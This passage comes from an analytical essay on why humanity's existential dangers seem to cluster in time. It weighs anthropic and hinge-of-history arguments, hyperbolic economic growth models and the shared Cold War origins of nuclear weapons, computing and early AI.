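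MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is like dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Every order of a shuffled pack is equally improbable, at about 1 in 10^68, but when the order is perfect, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled the pack. In his view, when people decide that they live at the most important moment ever, the most likely explanation is that their reasoning has gone wrong. He quotes Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who told his ruler that theirs was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He also admits that those who want more action against extinction, himself included, have a motive to overstate the danger.

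His inductive argument does not depend on priors. People's influence has grown over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so the people we could pass our resources to will probably have more influence than we do. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and could not have made a reasonable guess about how to help the distant future. Even in 1970, nobody had developed the idea of nuclear winter.

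Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has changed the claim. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when humanity might not survive. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive, in enormous numbers, which would remove any urgency about preventing extinction. If the future population is instead uncertain, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is the average of 1/N, where N is that population in millions. This can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the average of 1/N is at least 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, compared with MacAskill's figure of 1 in a million trillion for a future of a trillion trillion people.

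This correction removes the astronomical odds, but 1 in 77,000 is still too small to make the hinge claim probable. Mogensen also points out that the inductive argument implies that we are the most influential people so far, which is improbable under the self-sampling assumption. He finds the line between spending and investing unclear, because MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending.

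Mogensen (2019) had already argued in *Doomsday rings twice* that the self-sampling assumption can also imply that humanity will probably end soon. Suppose that 10 billion people live through the time of perils and are the most important people who ever live. They would make up 10 per cent of humanity if only 100 billion people ever exist, but 0.01 per cent if 100 trillion do. Being one of them is therefore 1,000 times as probable if humanity ends soon. Someone who had given an early end a 5 per cent chance should raise that to 98 per cent. Mogensen thinks we can avoid this conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future.

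Other critics of MacAskill think the surprising fact is how early we live. If humanity has a vast future, we are among the first 100 billion or so people, which is already astonishing under the self-sampling assumption. About a tenth of those people are alive today, so belonging to the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being that early. Given that we are early, unusual influence is fairly natural, because it is easier to destroy or steer a small population on one planet than a huge one spread across many stars.

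### From influence to dates

Most of this debate has no bearing on the clustering. Influence depends on a comparison with people who do not exist yet, whereas most of the arrival dates are in the past and can be checked. For example, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and that date does not depend on how many people live later. MacAskill's warning about bias applies mainly to the dates for AI and engineered pathogens, which rest on judgements about what a technology could do.

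His inductive argument can also be applied to dates. If knowledge keeps growing, new dangers may keep coming, and the present cluster may be only the start of a long series. Suppose a new danger arrived every 20 years from 1945 onwards. An observer in 2026 would see five dangers within 80 years and call them a cluster, while an observer in 2945 would see 51 spread evenly over a thousand years. Our position in time would then explain why the cluster looks so narrow, but not why the centuries before 1945 had no such dangers.

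MacAskill regards rapid economic and technological growth as the best argument for the hinge claim. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output per atom in the galaxy would be 10^19 times today's total world output, so growth this fast must be a brief phase. While it lasts, people work through the possible inventions more quickly and are more likely to reach the critical ones. If so, the dangers really did arrive close together, partly because of growth.

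### Lethal technologies and their survivors

If a technology is deadly enough, nobody survives long after its invention. Any such technologies that people observe must therefore be recent, and so close together in time. This could produce a cluster without any common cause.

The size of this effect depends on how deadly the technologies are. At Ord's rate of one in six per century, humanity has an 86 per cent chance of surviving for 80 years and a 23 per cent chance of surviving for 800. A history with 80-year-old dangers is therefore about 3.7 times as likely to have survivors as one with 800-year-old dangers. At one in a hundred per century, his figure for the twentieth century, it is only about 7.5 per cent more likely. The risk would have to be around 1 per cent a year, more than five times Ord's rate for this century, to eliminate nearly all the histories with older dangers. At that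 level, only about one history in 3,000 would last 800 years.

Our survival also cannot explain the timing we know from ordinary history. There were no atomic bombs in the twelfth century because nobody then knew any nuclear physics, and that would be true even if the bomb were harmless.

A better-known argument about survival concerns natural disasters. Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that observers can never find in their own past, because those catastrophes would have prevented the observers from existing. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a probability P of 0.5 of occurring during a given stretch of human evolution, and humanity has a probability Q of 0.1 of surviving it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is

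PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their history. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past gives no reliable estimate of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

They wrote mainly about natural hazards and say that human-made ones are generally difficult to learn about from deep history. Their argument matters here because it casts doubt on the low estimates of natural risk. If asteroids and eruptions are much more dangerous than survivors can tell, the recent human-made dangers stand out less.

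Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds against this possibility. They supposed that humans must reach some further step, such as language or science, before they can study their own past. If that step occurs randomly at a constant rate, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few populations that reached the step would have done so quickly, and their history would be much shorter than 200,000 years. The bias becomes severe only if the step takes close to 200,000 years with little variation. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

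Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. Suppose that n generations have passed with k eruptions, none of them fatal. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each generation and q the known chance of surviving one. The probability of that history is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

Only the last factor involves q, and it is the same for every value of p, so it cancels out when we compare values of p. Given enough generations, we should become confident that p is close to k/n, the frequency in the record. Thomas compares this to flipping a coin next to a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. Once you have counted the heads, the dog's silence gives you no further information about the coin.

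The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues take that existence as given and ask what survivors would see. Thomas replies that our survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and that this exactly offsets survivors' tendency to see too few of them. His argument seems stronger. Someone who survives walking across a field has learned something about how many landmines are in it, even though they couldn't have drawn the opposite conclusion if they had died.

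By the same reasoning, the years since 1945 are weak evidence about nuclear weapons, because each year without a catastrophe makes a high risk less likely. This counts somewhat against explaining the clustering by survival, since that explanation works only if the risk is high.

### Simulated histories

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can simulate people like us, almost none that can do so choose to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Some people add that simulators would favour dramatic periods, so a simulated person should expect to live in a century of converging dangers. The idea appeals to some people who find it strange that we live so early in history, because a simulated person only appears to live early.

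The argument works only if a computer program can have conscious experiences. It also requires that some civilisation survives its own dangers and then simulates a great many histories with people in them. That civilisation must prefer to simulate turbulent periods, perhaps for entertainment or to study how civilisations get through them. Finally, the argument requires us to reason as if we were a random sample of everyone with experiences like ours, simulated or not.

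Many people reject at least one of these premises. Some philosophers deny that running a program is enough to produce consciousness. An advanced civilisation might also think it cruel to simulate wars and famines, or have better uses for its computers, and nobody has any evidence about what simulators would enjoy. The sampling premise is disputed too, because the answer can depend on which observers we count. According to Mogensen, Bostrom himself trusts such reasoning only when it relies on very weak assumptions about which ones to count. The argument also has a circularity problem, because our reasons for expecting huge simulations come from the physics and computing we observe, and if we are simulated, these may be nothing like those in the simulators' world.

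Even if every premise were true, the dates might still need explaining. If the simulators copied a real history, the four dangers also arrived together in that history, and something in it must explain why. If they invented the history, the dates reflect their preferences, and nobody inside the simulation could discover this by studying how physicists, factories and laboratories produced the dangers.

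## Does accelerating growth bring the dangers close together?

Economic growth is the most familiar candidate for a common cause, and it could bring the dangers close together even if they had nothing else in common. Suppose that each danger becomes possible once people reach some level of capability, meaning their technical and economic power. Let K₁ be the level needed for one danger and K₂ the higher level needed for another. If capability grows at a constant rate g, compounded continuously, the number of years between the two arrivals is

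ln(K₂/K₁) / g

If the second danger takes ten times as much capability as the first, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. The gap is then about 2,300 years at growth of 0.1 per cent a year, 77 years at 3 per cent and 8 years at 30 per cent. The world economy now grows at roughly 3 per cent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and examines whether AI could cause it before 2100.

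Growth really has sped up by about this much. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts world output at $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. Average growth was therefore about 0.05 per cent a year before 1820 and 2.3 per cent afterwards. A tenfold rise takes about 4,400 years at the earlier rate and 100 years at the later one.

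However, output grew about 460-fold before 1820 and only about 100-fold after it. If every tenfold rise in output were equally likely to contain a given danger's threshold, each danger would have had a 57 per cent chance of arriving before 1820, and there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all four arriving later. Fast growth explains why dangers with high thresholds arrive close together, but not why their thresholds are high. Perhaps these dangers need kinds of science that no farming society had.

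### Growth that speeds itself up

In exponential growth, the growth rate stays fixed however large the total becomes. In hyperbolic growth, it rises with the total. The simplest case is

dN/dt = aN²

where N is the size of the population or economy and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by N gives a growth rate of aN, so something twice as large grows twice as fast. Dividing by N² instead and integrating gives

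N = 1 / [a(t₀ − t)]

where t₀ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. For N to double, the time left until t₀ must halve, so the doubling time is always half the time left. With 1,000 years to go, the first doubling takes 500 years, the next 250 and the next 125. An unlimited number of doublings fits into the 1,000 years.

If capability had followed such a curve towards 2027, each tenfold rise would have used up nine-tenths of the time left before that date. A danger that arrived in 1945 would have been followed by one with a threshold ten times as high in 2019, and one a hundred times as high in 2026. Dangers evenly spaced in difficulty would arrive closer and closer together.

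The actual dates don't show this pattern. If we date the four dangers from the first appearance of each technology, the gaps between them are 145, 11 and 17 years. If we date them from when each could cripple civilisation, the gaps are roughly 2, 73 and 0 years. But nobody knows how the thresholds are spaced, so this is only weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerns world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the observation that most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural limits and grow faster. The three authors, who worked in an electrical engineering department, collected 24 estimates of world population covering nearly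 two thousand years. They dropped any that seemed merely to copy another, and fitted a curve to the rest:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The typical error was about 7 per cent. The paper's title gives the end date as Friday 13 November 2026 (2026.87), though the margin was five and a half years either way.

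They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They used the joke to argue for birth control. Technology had always managed to feed the growing population, they wrote, so our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

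As of early October 2026, the date is about five weeks away. The table compares the formula with actual population, using figures up to 1990 from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993).

| Year | 1960 formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6.1 billion |
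| October 2026 | about 1,700 billion | a little over 8 billion |

For thirty years the population forecast was, if anything, too low. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, when the formula implied only 1.7 per cent. By 1980, actual growth had slowed to 1.8 per cent, while the formula required 2.1 per cent. But population was by then well above the forecast, and did not fall below it until the 1990s. This is why people date the forecast's failure anywhere from the 1960s to 2000.

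*End of the world in 2026?* reports that moving the date when the formula reaches infinity to 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17 gives a reasonable fit to the newer data as well. The formula is not much use for predicting dates if such a small change in the exponent allows a delay of 73 years.

### People, output and milestones

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a formula but no economic theory behind it. Kremer, an economist, supplied one. He assumed that more people means more inventors, because each person has the same chance of thinking of something new and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population, p, which we can write as sp, where s is research productivity per person. He also assumed that for most of history, people had more children whenever technology allowed them to, until income fell back to subsistence.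 If land's share of output is L, population then grows 1/L times as fast as technology, so

(1/p) dp/dt = (s/L) p

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with a equal to s/L. Kremer thought one-third was a generous estimate for L. At that value, population would grow three times as fast as technology.

He tested this on world population estimates from one million BC to 1990. On average, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The result was nearly the same when he looked only at the period after 200 BC.

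Kremer's most interesting test compared isolated regions instead of growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, where people lacked even the boomerang. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. The chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by luck is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island counts as a fifth. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size, but they are separate cases, which are rare in this subject.

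Roodman studied world output instead of population. He added random shocks, both good and bad, such as plagues, to the hyperbolic model and fitted it to the record from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Starting from 2019, the median simulation reaches infinite output in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. In the fitted model, output is almost certain to become infinite eventually. Roodman does not believe this prediction, and takes the infinities as a sign that an economy which speeds up as it grows is unstable and could collapse as well as boom.

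He also checked how well the model would have predicted output at each date from earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model expected, and all four figures since 1990 were low. So growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution than the long-run trend implied, and recent growth has been slower. This is a reason to examine the nineteenth century in particular when explaining the clustering, rather than attributing all of it to a single growth curve that began in the Stone Age.

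*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) extended the idea to billions of years. Korotayev used two lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation, which the physicists Theodore Modis and Alexander Panov had compiled from entirely separate sources. He measured the rate of change as one divided by the number of years to the next milestone. A hyperbola fitted each list with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.998. The fitted curve reaches infinity in 2029 for Modis's list and in 2027 for Panov's.

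The fit is less impressive than it looks, because people know recent history in more detail. Anyone who lists the great turning points is therefore likely to name several from the past few centuries and only a few from the Jurassic. If the milestones thin out steadily further back in time, the fit will be a hyperbola that ends soon after the list was written. Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004. A fairer test would use lists from 1800 or 1900. If fits to those lists also gave a date around 2027, the acceleration would be much harder to dismiss.

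Modis's list gives the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy as parts of a single milestone, dated to about 1950. These are close to the roots of three of the four dangers, so an explanation based on the list would assume the coincidence it is meant to explain. Korotayev had many complaints about how both men chose and dated their milestones, and took the lists seriously only because they gave such similar results. He thinks the end date, around 2029, marks a turning point after which change slows down, rather than an explosion of technology. He also thinks population and output had already left their accelerating paths by about 1973.

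### Why the acceleration stopped

Scott Alexander, who argued against deBoer that inventions follow economic progress and not the calendar, also has an explanation for the break, though he considers it very speculative. For most of history, more wealth meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventors. Around 1960 this loop broke because people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Wealth went instead into machines such as tractors, which can replace farmhands but can't invent better tractors. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop, since money could then buy more researchers directly.

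The first half of this account has good support. Kremer extended his model so that families have fewer children once income is high enough, and population growth then levels off without famine or collapse. Davidson notes that output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though growth in world output sped up over the past 10,000. He thinks standard growth theory, combined with falling birth rates, can explain both facts. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if new ideas become harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, so it is unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880.

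The second half is a prediction that world output figures don't yet support, because the world economy still grows at an ordinary rate. The slowdown may also have had more to do with ideas than with births. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and that it is hard to tell a permanent slowdown from a century-long pause.

Who is right matters little for the clustering. Growth stopped accelerating at about the time that engineered pathogens and AI were getting started, so continuing hyperbolic growth cannot explain their dates. But the threshold model works as long as growth is fast. At 3 per cent a year, it takes less than eighty years to get from one threshold to another ten times higher, whether or not the growth rate is rising.

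### How much to trust the ancient figures

Most of the studies above depend on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes them as saying, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Their estimates for dates before 200 BC are based on archaeology and anthropology, not censuses.

Other datasets provide only a limited check. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his population estimates before 1500. Another economist, Brad De Long, writes on Equitable Growth that estimates can agree without being correct.

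The output figures also depend on the population figures. Hanson (2000) explains that De Long found a relation between population growth and income per person in data from roughly 1850 to 1950, and used it to fill in missing values for earlier times. Roodman's starting figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. A graph of world output before about 1800 is therefore mostly a graph of population, and its hyperbolic shape is not a second piece of evidence.

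Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has pressed this objection furthest. He argues that the early data are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a long period of slow growth followed by one great change around the Industrial Revolution. Kremer had anticipated part of the problem. He argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too high. He also found the same relationship in three other sets of estimates. But if everyone copied the same guesses, shared errors are a bigger worry than random ones.

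Garfinkel's objection is a serious problem for extending the curve into the future. It is much less serious for the claim that growth brought the dangers together, because one sudden change in growth would do that as well as a smooth curve. Even if Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, average growth before 1820 was between 0.03 and 0.07 per cent a year. At those rates a tenfold rise took between 3,200 and 7,100 years, whereas a tenfold rise since 1820 has taken 100 years.

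### Climate change and the surge after 1950

Climate change fits the growth explanation best. Energy use, fertiliser use, water use, carbon emissions and much else have risen steeply since about 1950, a pattern called the Great Acceleration. Fossil-fuel emissions of carbon dioxide have grown by about 2.5 per cent a year, from about 6 billion tonnes in 1950 to more than six times that now.

Global warming depends mostly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted. When yearly emissions grow at a steady rate g, half of the total at any time was emitted in the previous ln(2)/g years, which at 2.5 per cent is 28 years. This is close to the real figure, since people have emitted roughly half of all fossil carbon dioxide since the early 1990s. A society can therefore burn coal for 150 years with little effect on the climate and then do most of the damage within a lifetime. That is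 why climate change became dangerous in the same period as nuclear weapons, although coal is a much older technology.

Slower growth helps less with climate change than one might expect, because carbon dioxide accumulates and the danger keeps increasing even when emissions level off. Roodman built a version of his growth model in which the economy uses up natural resources, such as the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. At first, sunlight slowly adds to the stock of resources, so output takes off a thousand years earlier. The growing economy then uses up resources much faster, and both resources and output crash. He hopes this is unrealistic, since the model does not let people change course, for instance by switching to clean energy.

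The surge in growth came too late to explain the atomic bomb, but it explains how an old technology became dangerous, and it probably helped pay for the laboratories and computers behind the newer dangerous technologies.

### Danger that rises and then falls

If growth keeps producing dangers, the present cluster should be the start of a long series. Some economists think growth might also end the series. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk follows an upside-down U, rising as societies develop and falling once they are rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have argued that pollution follows it.

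Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed the idea into a model of the hazard rate, δ, which is the risk of existential catastrophe per year:

δ = c × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that society consumes, and c, α and β are positive constants. Better technology makes life more dangerous if nothing else changes. Society can reduce the danger by lowering x, either by banning risky products or by spending on precautions such as pandemic detection.

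A planner chooses x to get the most value from the present and the future. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and have less of a future to lose, so the planner leaves x at 1 and the risk rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival becomes worth more. The paper calls safety "a luxury" because the planner begins to give up consumption for it only once people are rich enough.

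Whether this is enough depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is greater than 1, the risk eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

In the paper's main simulation, γ is 1.5 and the first year is 1949, about when war between nuclear-armed superpowers became possible. The yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and peaks at just under 0.2 per cent around 2050. Under the paper's formulas, risk grows by 2 per cent a year before the peak but eventually shrinks by only 0.4 per cent a year. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the illustration clear, so these figures are not a forecast.

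In this model, the dangerous period has an end as well as a beginning. Growth that packs the dangers into fewer years also shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Returning to the technology of 1924 would mean living through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

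According to *Summary*, an outline of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper on existential risk, he objected that the 2020 draft made risk depend on how much people consume, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology itself. If so, becoming richer gives no strong reason to expect safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers him, since technology raises the risk directly in it.

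It does, but only by assuming that β is greater than α, which means that society can always lower the risk by holding consumption steady and spending all its new wealth on safety. That seems plausible for climate change, where clean energy is expensive but available. It is much less obvious for engineered pathogens or AI, where causing a disaster may be far cheaper than preventing one.

The model also assumes that somebody acts on the danger in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that poor coordination could prevent the decline in risk, and that an AI whose values people fixed before they understood the danger might never take precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to growth that speeds up every technology together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival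 falls to zero.

The model explains little about the clustering itself. It has a single hazard rate that rises smoothly, with no separate dangers or arrival dates, and it is built on the assumption that technology makes the world more dangerous. But it does provide a reason why the dangers might be bunched at one end of history rather than spread over all the centuries to come.

### The century or the year?

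At best, growth explains why the dangers fall within the same few centuries, but not why they fall in particular years. Roodman's simulated histories all start from the same economy in 10,000 BCE and follow the same equation, yet output explodes by 3000 BCE in one and still has not exploded by 5000 CE in others. Dangers with similar thresholds would arrive close together in any history where output exploded, but that could happen in the Bronze Age or three thousand years from now.

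Within our own history, a small uncertainty about a threshold becomes a large uncertainty about a date. At 3 per cent growth, misjudging a threshold by a factor of two moves the estimated arrival date by 23 years. Nobody has measured the thresholds, and if we infer the atomic bomb's threshold from its arrival in 1945, the model will fit any date.

Dangers can also increase without much economic growth. Between the first atomic test in 1945 and the first thermonuclear test in 1952, the power of the largest bomb rose several hundredfold. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would expand by only about 23 per cent in seven years. The hydrogen bomb came when it did because physicists worked out how to build one and a government funded the work, and a somewhat poorer country could have done the same.

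The model's greatest simplification is to treat capability as one quantity. Different fields advance at very different speeds. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so it grew tenfold in less than seven years, while the world economy took more than half a century to grow tenfold. A society can also have a lot of one kind of capability and none of another. If nobody had discovered nuclear fission, the United States of 1945 would still have had its factories, coal smoke and wealth, but it could not have built the atomic bomb.

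## Do the dangerous technologies come from the same science and institutions?

If the discoveries behind the four dangers came from the same laboratories, machines and budgets, that shared origin could be a more specific explanation than economic growth for why the dangers arrived together. Historians can check each of the six pairs of dangers by tracing people, equipment and money from one field to the other.

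In the table below, a link is strong if such transfers did a lot to make one of the dangers possible, partial if they helped but other routes mattered more, and weak if the two fields share little beyond belonging to the same industrial societies.

| Pair | Link | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and AI | Strong, through computing | Early computers did hydrogen-bomb calculations, and the US military paid for much of early AI |
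| AI and engineered pathogens | Partial until about 2012, strong since | Software assembles genomes, predicts protein shapes and now designs simple viruses |
| Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens | Partial | Weapons laboratories helped to start genome databases and the Human Genome Project |
| Fossil fuels and nuclear weapons | Partial | Coal supplied some of the power for enriching uranium |
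| Fossil fuels and AI | Partial | Coal and gas supply over half of data centres' electricity |
| Fossil fuels and engineered pathogens | Weak | Laboratories use the same power and materials as everyone else |

### The bomb and the computer

The scientists who built the atomic bombs of 1945 had no electronic computer. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Computing and the Manhattan Project* (2014), the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico relied on desk calculators and IBM punched-card machines. When the staff raced the two, the calculator operators kept pace with the machines for about a day, until they got tired.

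The US Army had meanwhile paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, to calculate tables for aiming artillery. The war ended before the artillery program was running, so ENIAC's first job came from Los Alamos. The American Physical Society's *December 1945* describes how six women programmers helped load the problem without knowing what it was for, and dates the first run to 10 December. The Los Alamos program is still classified. Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* describes the problem as a greatly simplified model of how a hydrogen bomb might ignite.

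The mathematician John von Neumann connected the two projects. At Los Alamos he used IBM tabulating machines to study the shock waves that compress a bomb's core, and he began to imagine a machine that could do any calculation. Near the end of the war he circulated a report on how to design one, which drew heavily on the ideas of ENIAC's inventors. Most computers still follow the report's basic plan. The computer he built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton became the model for more than twenty others.

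Weapons work also changed how people used computers. Scientists at Los Alamos wanted to know how fast free neutrons multiply as a bomb begins to explode. The number of neutrons grows roughly exponentially, and the faster it grows, the more of the fuel splits before the bomb blows itself apart. Nobody could directly solve the equations for so many collisions. So von Neumann and another mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam, proposed the Monte Carlo method, which simulates a sample of neutrons and uses random numbers to determine what happens to each.

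In von Neumann's plan of March 1947, each punched card described one neutron. ENIAC would read the card and use a random number to set how far the neutron travelled before it hit something. A second random number would determine whether the nucleus absorbed the neutron, deflected it, or split and released up to four more. ENIAC would then punch new cards for the surviving neutrons, and operators would feed these back in. The method let designers compare bombs without using up scarce uranium. There was much room for improvement, since the Hiroshima bomb had split only about 1 per cent of its fuel. To run a more ambitious version, von Neumann's group and the Army's staff converted ENIAC to a new system of programming. Klara von Neumann helped to write the resulting program, which ran in April 1948. Haigh and colleagues conclude that it was the first program in the modern style that any computer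 executed.

Computers then helped to produce the hydrogen bomb itself. The New York Review of Books reports that the Princeton machine ran thermonuclear calculations around the clock for sixty days in the summer of 1951. The United States tested the bomb late the next year. (The museum's account credits a Los Alamos computer with these calculations. That looks like a mix-up between two machines called MANIAC, because Los Alamos had only punched-card machines until 1952.) But hand calculation still mattered. Ulam and a colleague used it to find that Edward Teller's first design would probably fail, and Ulam then thought of one that could work.

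Some writers connect the technologies even more closely. Wired's *Q&A* (2012), an interview with the historian George Dyson, opens with the claim that the same group of young people invented the bomb and the computer at the same time. The description of Dyson's book at the bookshop Powell's says it is "no coincidence" that the hydrogen bomb and the computer appeared together.

This goes too far. ENIAC's designers were not bomb physicists. Alan Turing had worked out the theory of a universal computer in 1936, while solving a problem in pure logic, and British teams had stored-program computers running in 1948 and 1949, before the Princeton machine was finished. Physics World's *Von Neumann's computer* (2012) calls Dyson's history "fascinating but flawed". The records support the narrower claim that bomb designers were among the first and most demanding users of computers, and that computers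 helped them build the hydrogen bomb of 1952, which was hundreds of times more powerful than the atomic bombs of 1945. That is still a strong link between computing and the hydrogen bomb, but it does not extend to the earlier weapons.

### Who paid for early AI

The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 was a civilian event. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) records that the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, gave it $7,500 and that companies paid for their own researchers to attend.

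The US military was already funding some of the work presented there. The Air Force paid for nearly all the research on Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. The money went through RAND, the think tank the Air Force had set up after the war. The program ran on Johnniac, a computer named after von Neumann. The Navy funded the laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network.

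Funding for AI grew sharply after 1962, when the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, opened an office for information processing. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, thought AI was a key to better military command systems. One ARPA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, or about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant each year.

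How much this shaped the field is disputed. Thomas Haigh, the historian who co-wrote the ENIAC study, cites Paul Edwards in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Edwards placed early AI within an impossible effort to enclose the United States in a high-technology shield. Haigh himself sees the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. His view fits ARPA's early practice of funding people it knew and asking for few specific results. That changed in 1973, when Congress barred the agency from funding work with no direct military use.

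Haigh's more important point is that AI's military funding was not unusual. Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research money in the 1950s. If two unrelated fields each had an 80 per cent chance of a military patron, both would have one 64 per cent of the time. A shared patron is therefore poor evidence of a special connection between nuclear weapons and AI. The machines and mathematicians they shared are much better evidence.

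The connection had weakened by the time AI became powerful. The neural network that set off the present boom in 2012 ran on two graphics cards made for video games, and private companies have paid for most of the largest models since. Some of the mathematics did come from the weapons laboratories. In 1953 a Los Alamos group published a Monte Carlo technique, the Metropolis algorithm, and in the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and others used a technique derived from it to train a kind of neural network called a Boltzmann machine. Today's chatbots work differently, though, so their connection to that work is mostly indirect.

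### Computers and genomes

Biologists first spliced genes in 1973, using enzymes and bacteria, and computers played no real part. The two teams whose 2012 papers described altered bird flu viruses also relied mainly on laboratory work. If either date marks the arrival of engineered pathogens, computing played at most a supporting role.

Since then biology has come to depend on computers, and the cost of reading DNA shows the extent and limits of this dependence. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. In 2025 the company Ultima Genomics advertised a price of $80. If the cost had halved every two years, roughly in step with the price of computing, it would still have been about $66,000 in 2022, so much of the fall must have come from better chemistry and better cameras.

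But the cheap machines would be useless without software. Most of them read DNA in fragments of around 150 letters. A human genome has about three billion letters, and laboratories usually read each letter about thirty times to catch errors, which produces about 600 million fragments. A program then has to work out where each fragment belongs.

Researchers have since applied AI to harder tasks. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes with about the same accuracy as experiments, and a public database now contains more than 200 million of its predictions. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century, so the AI also depended on biology.

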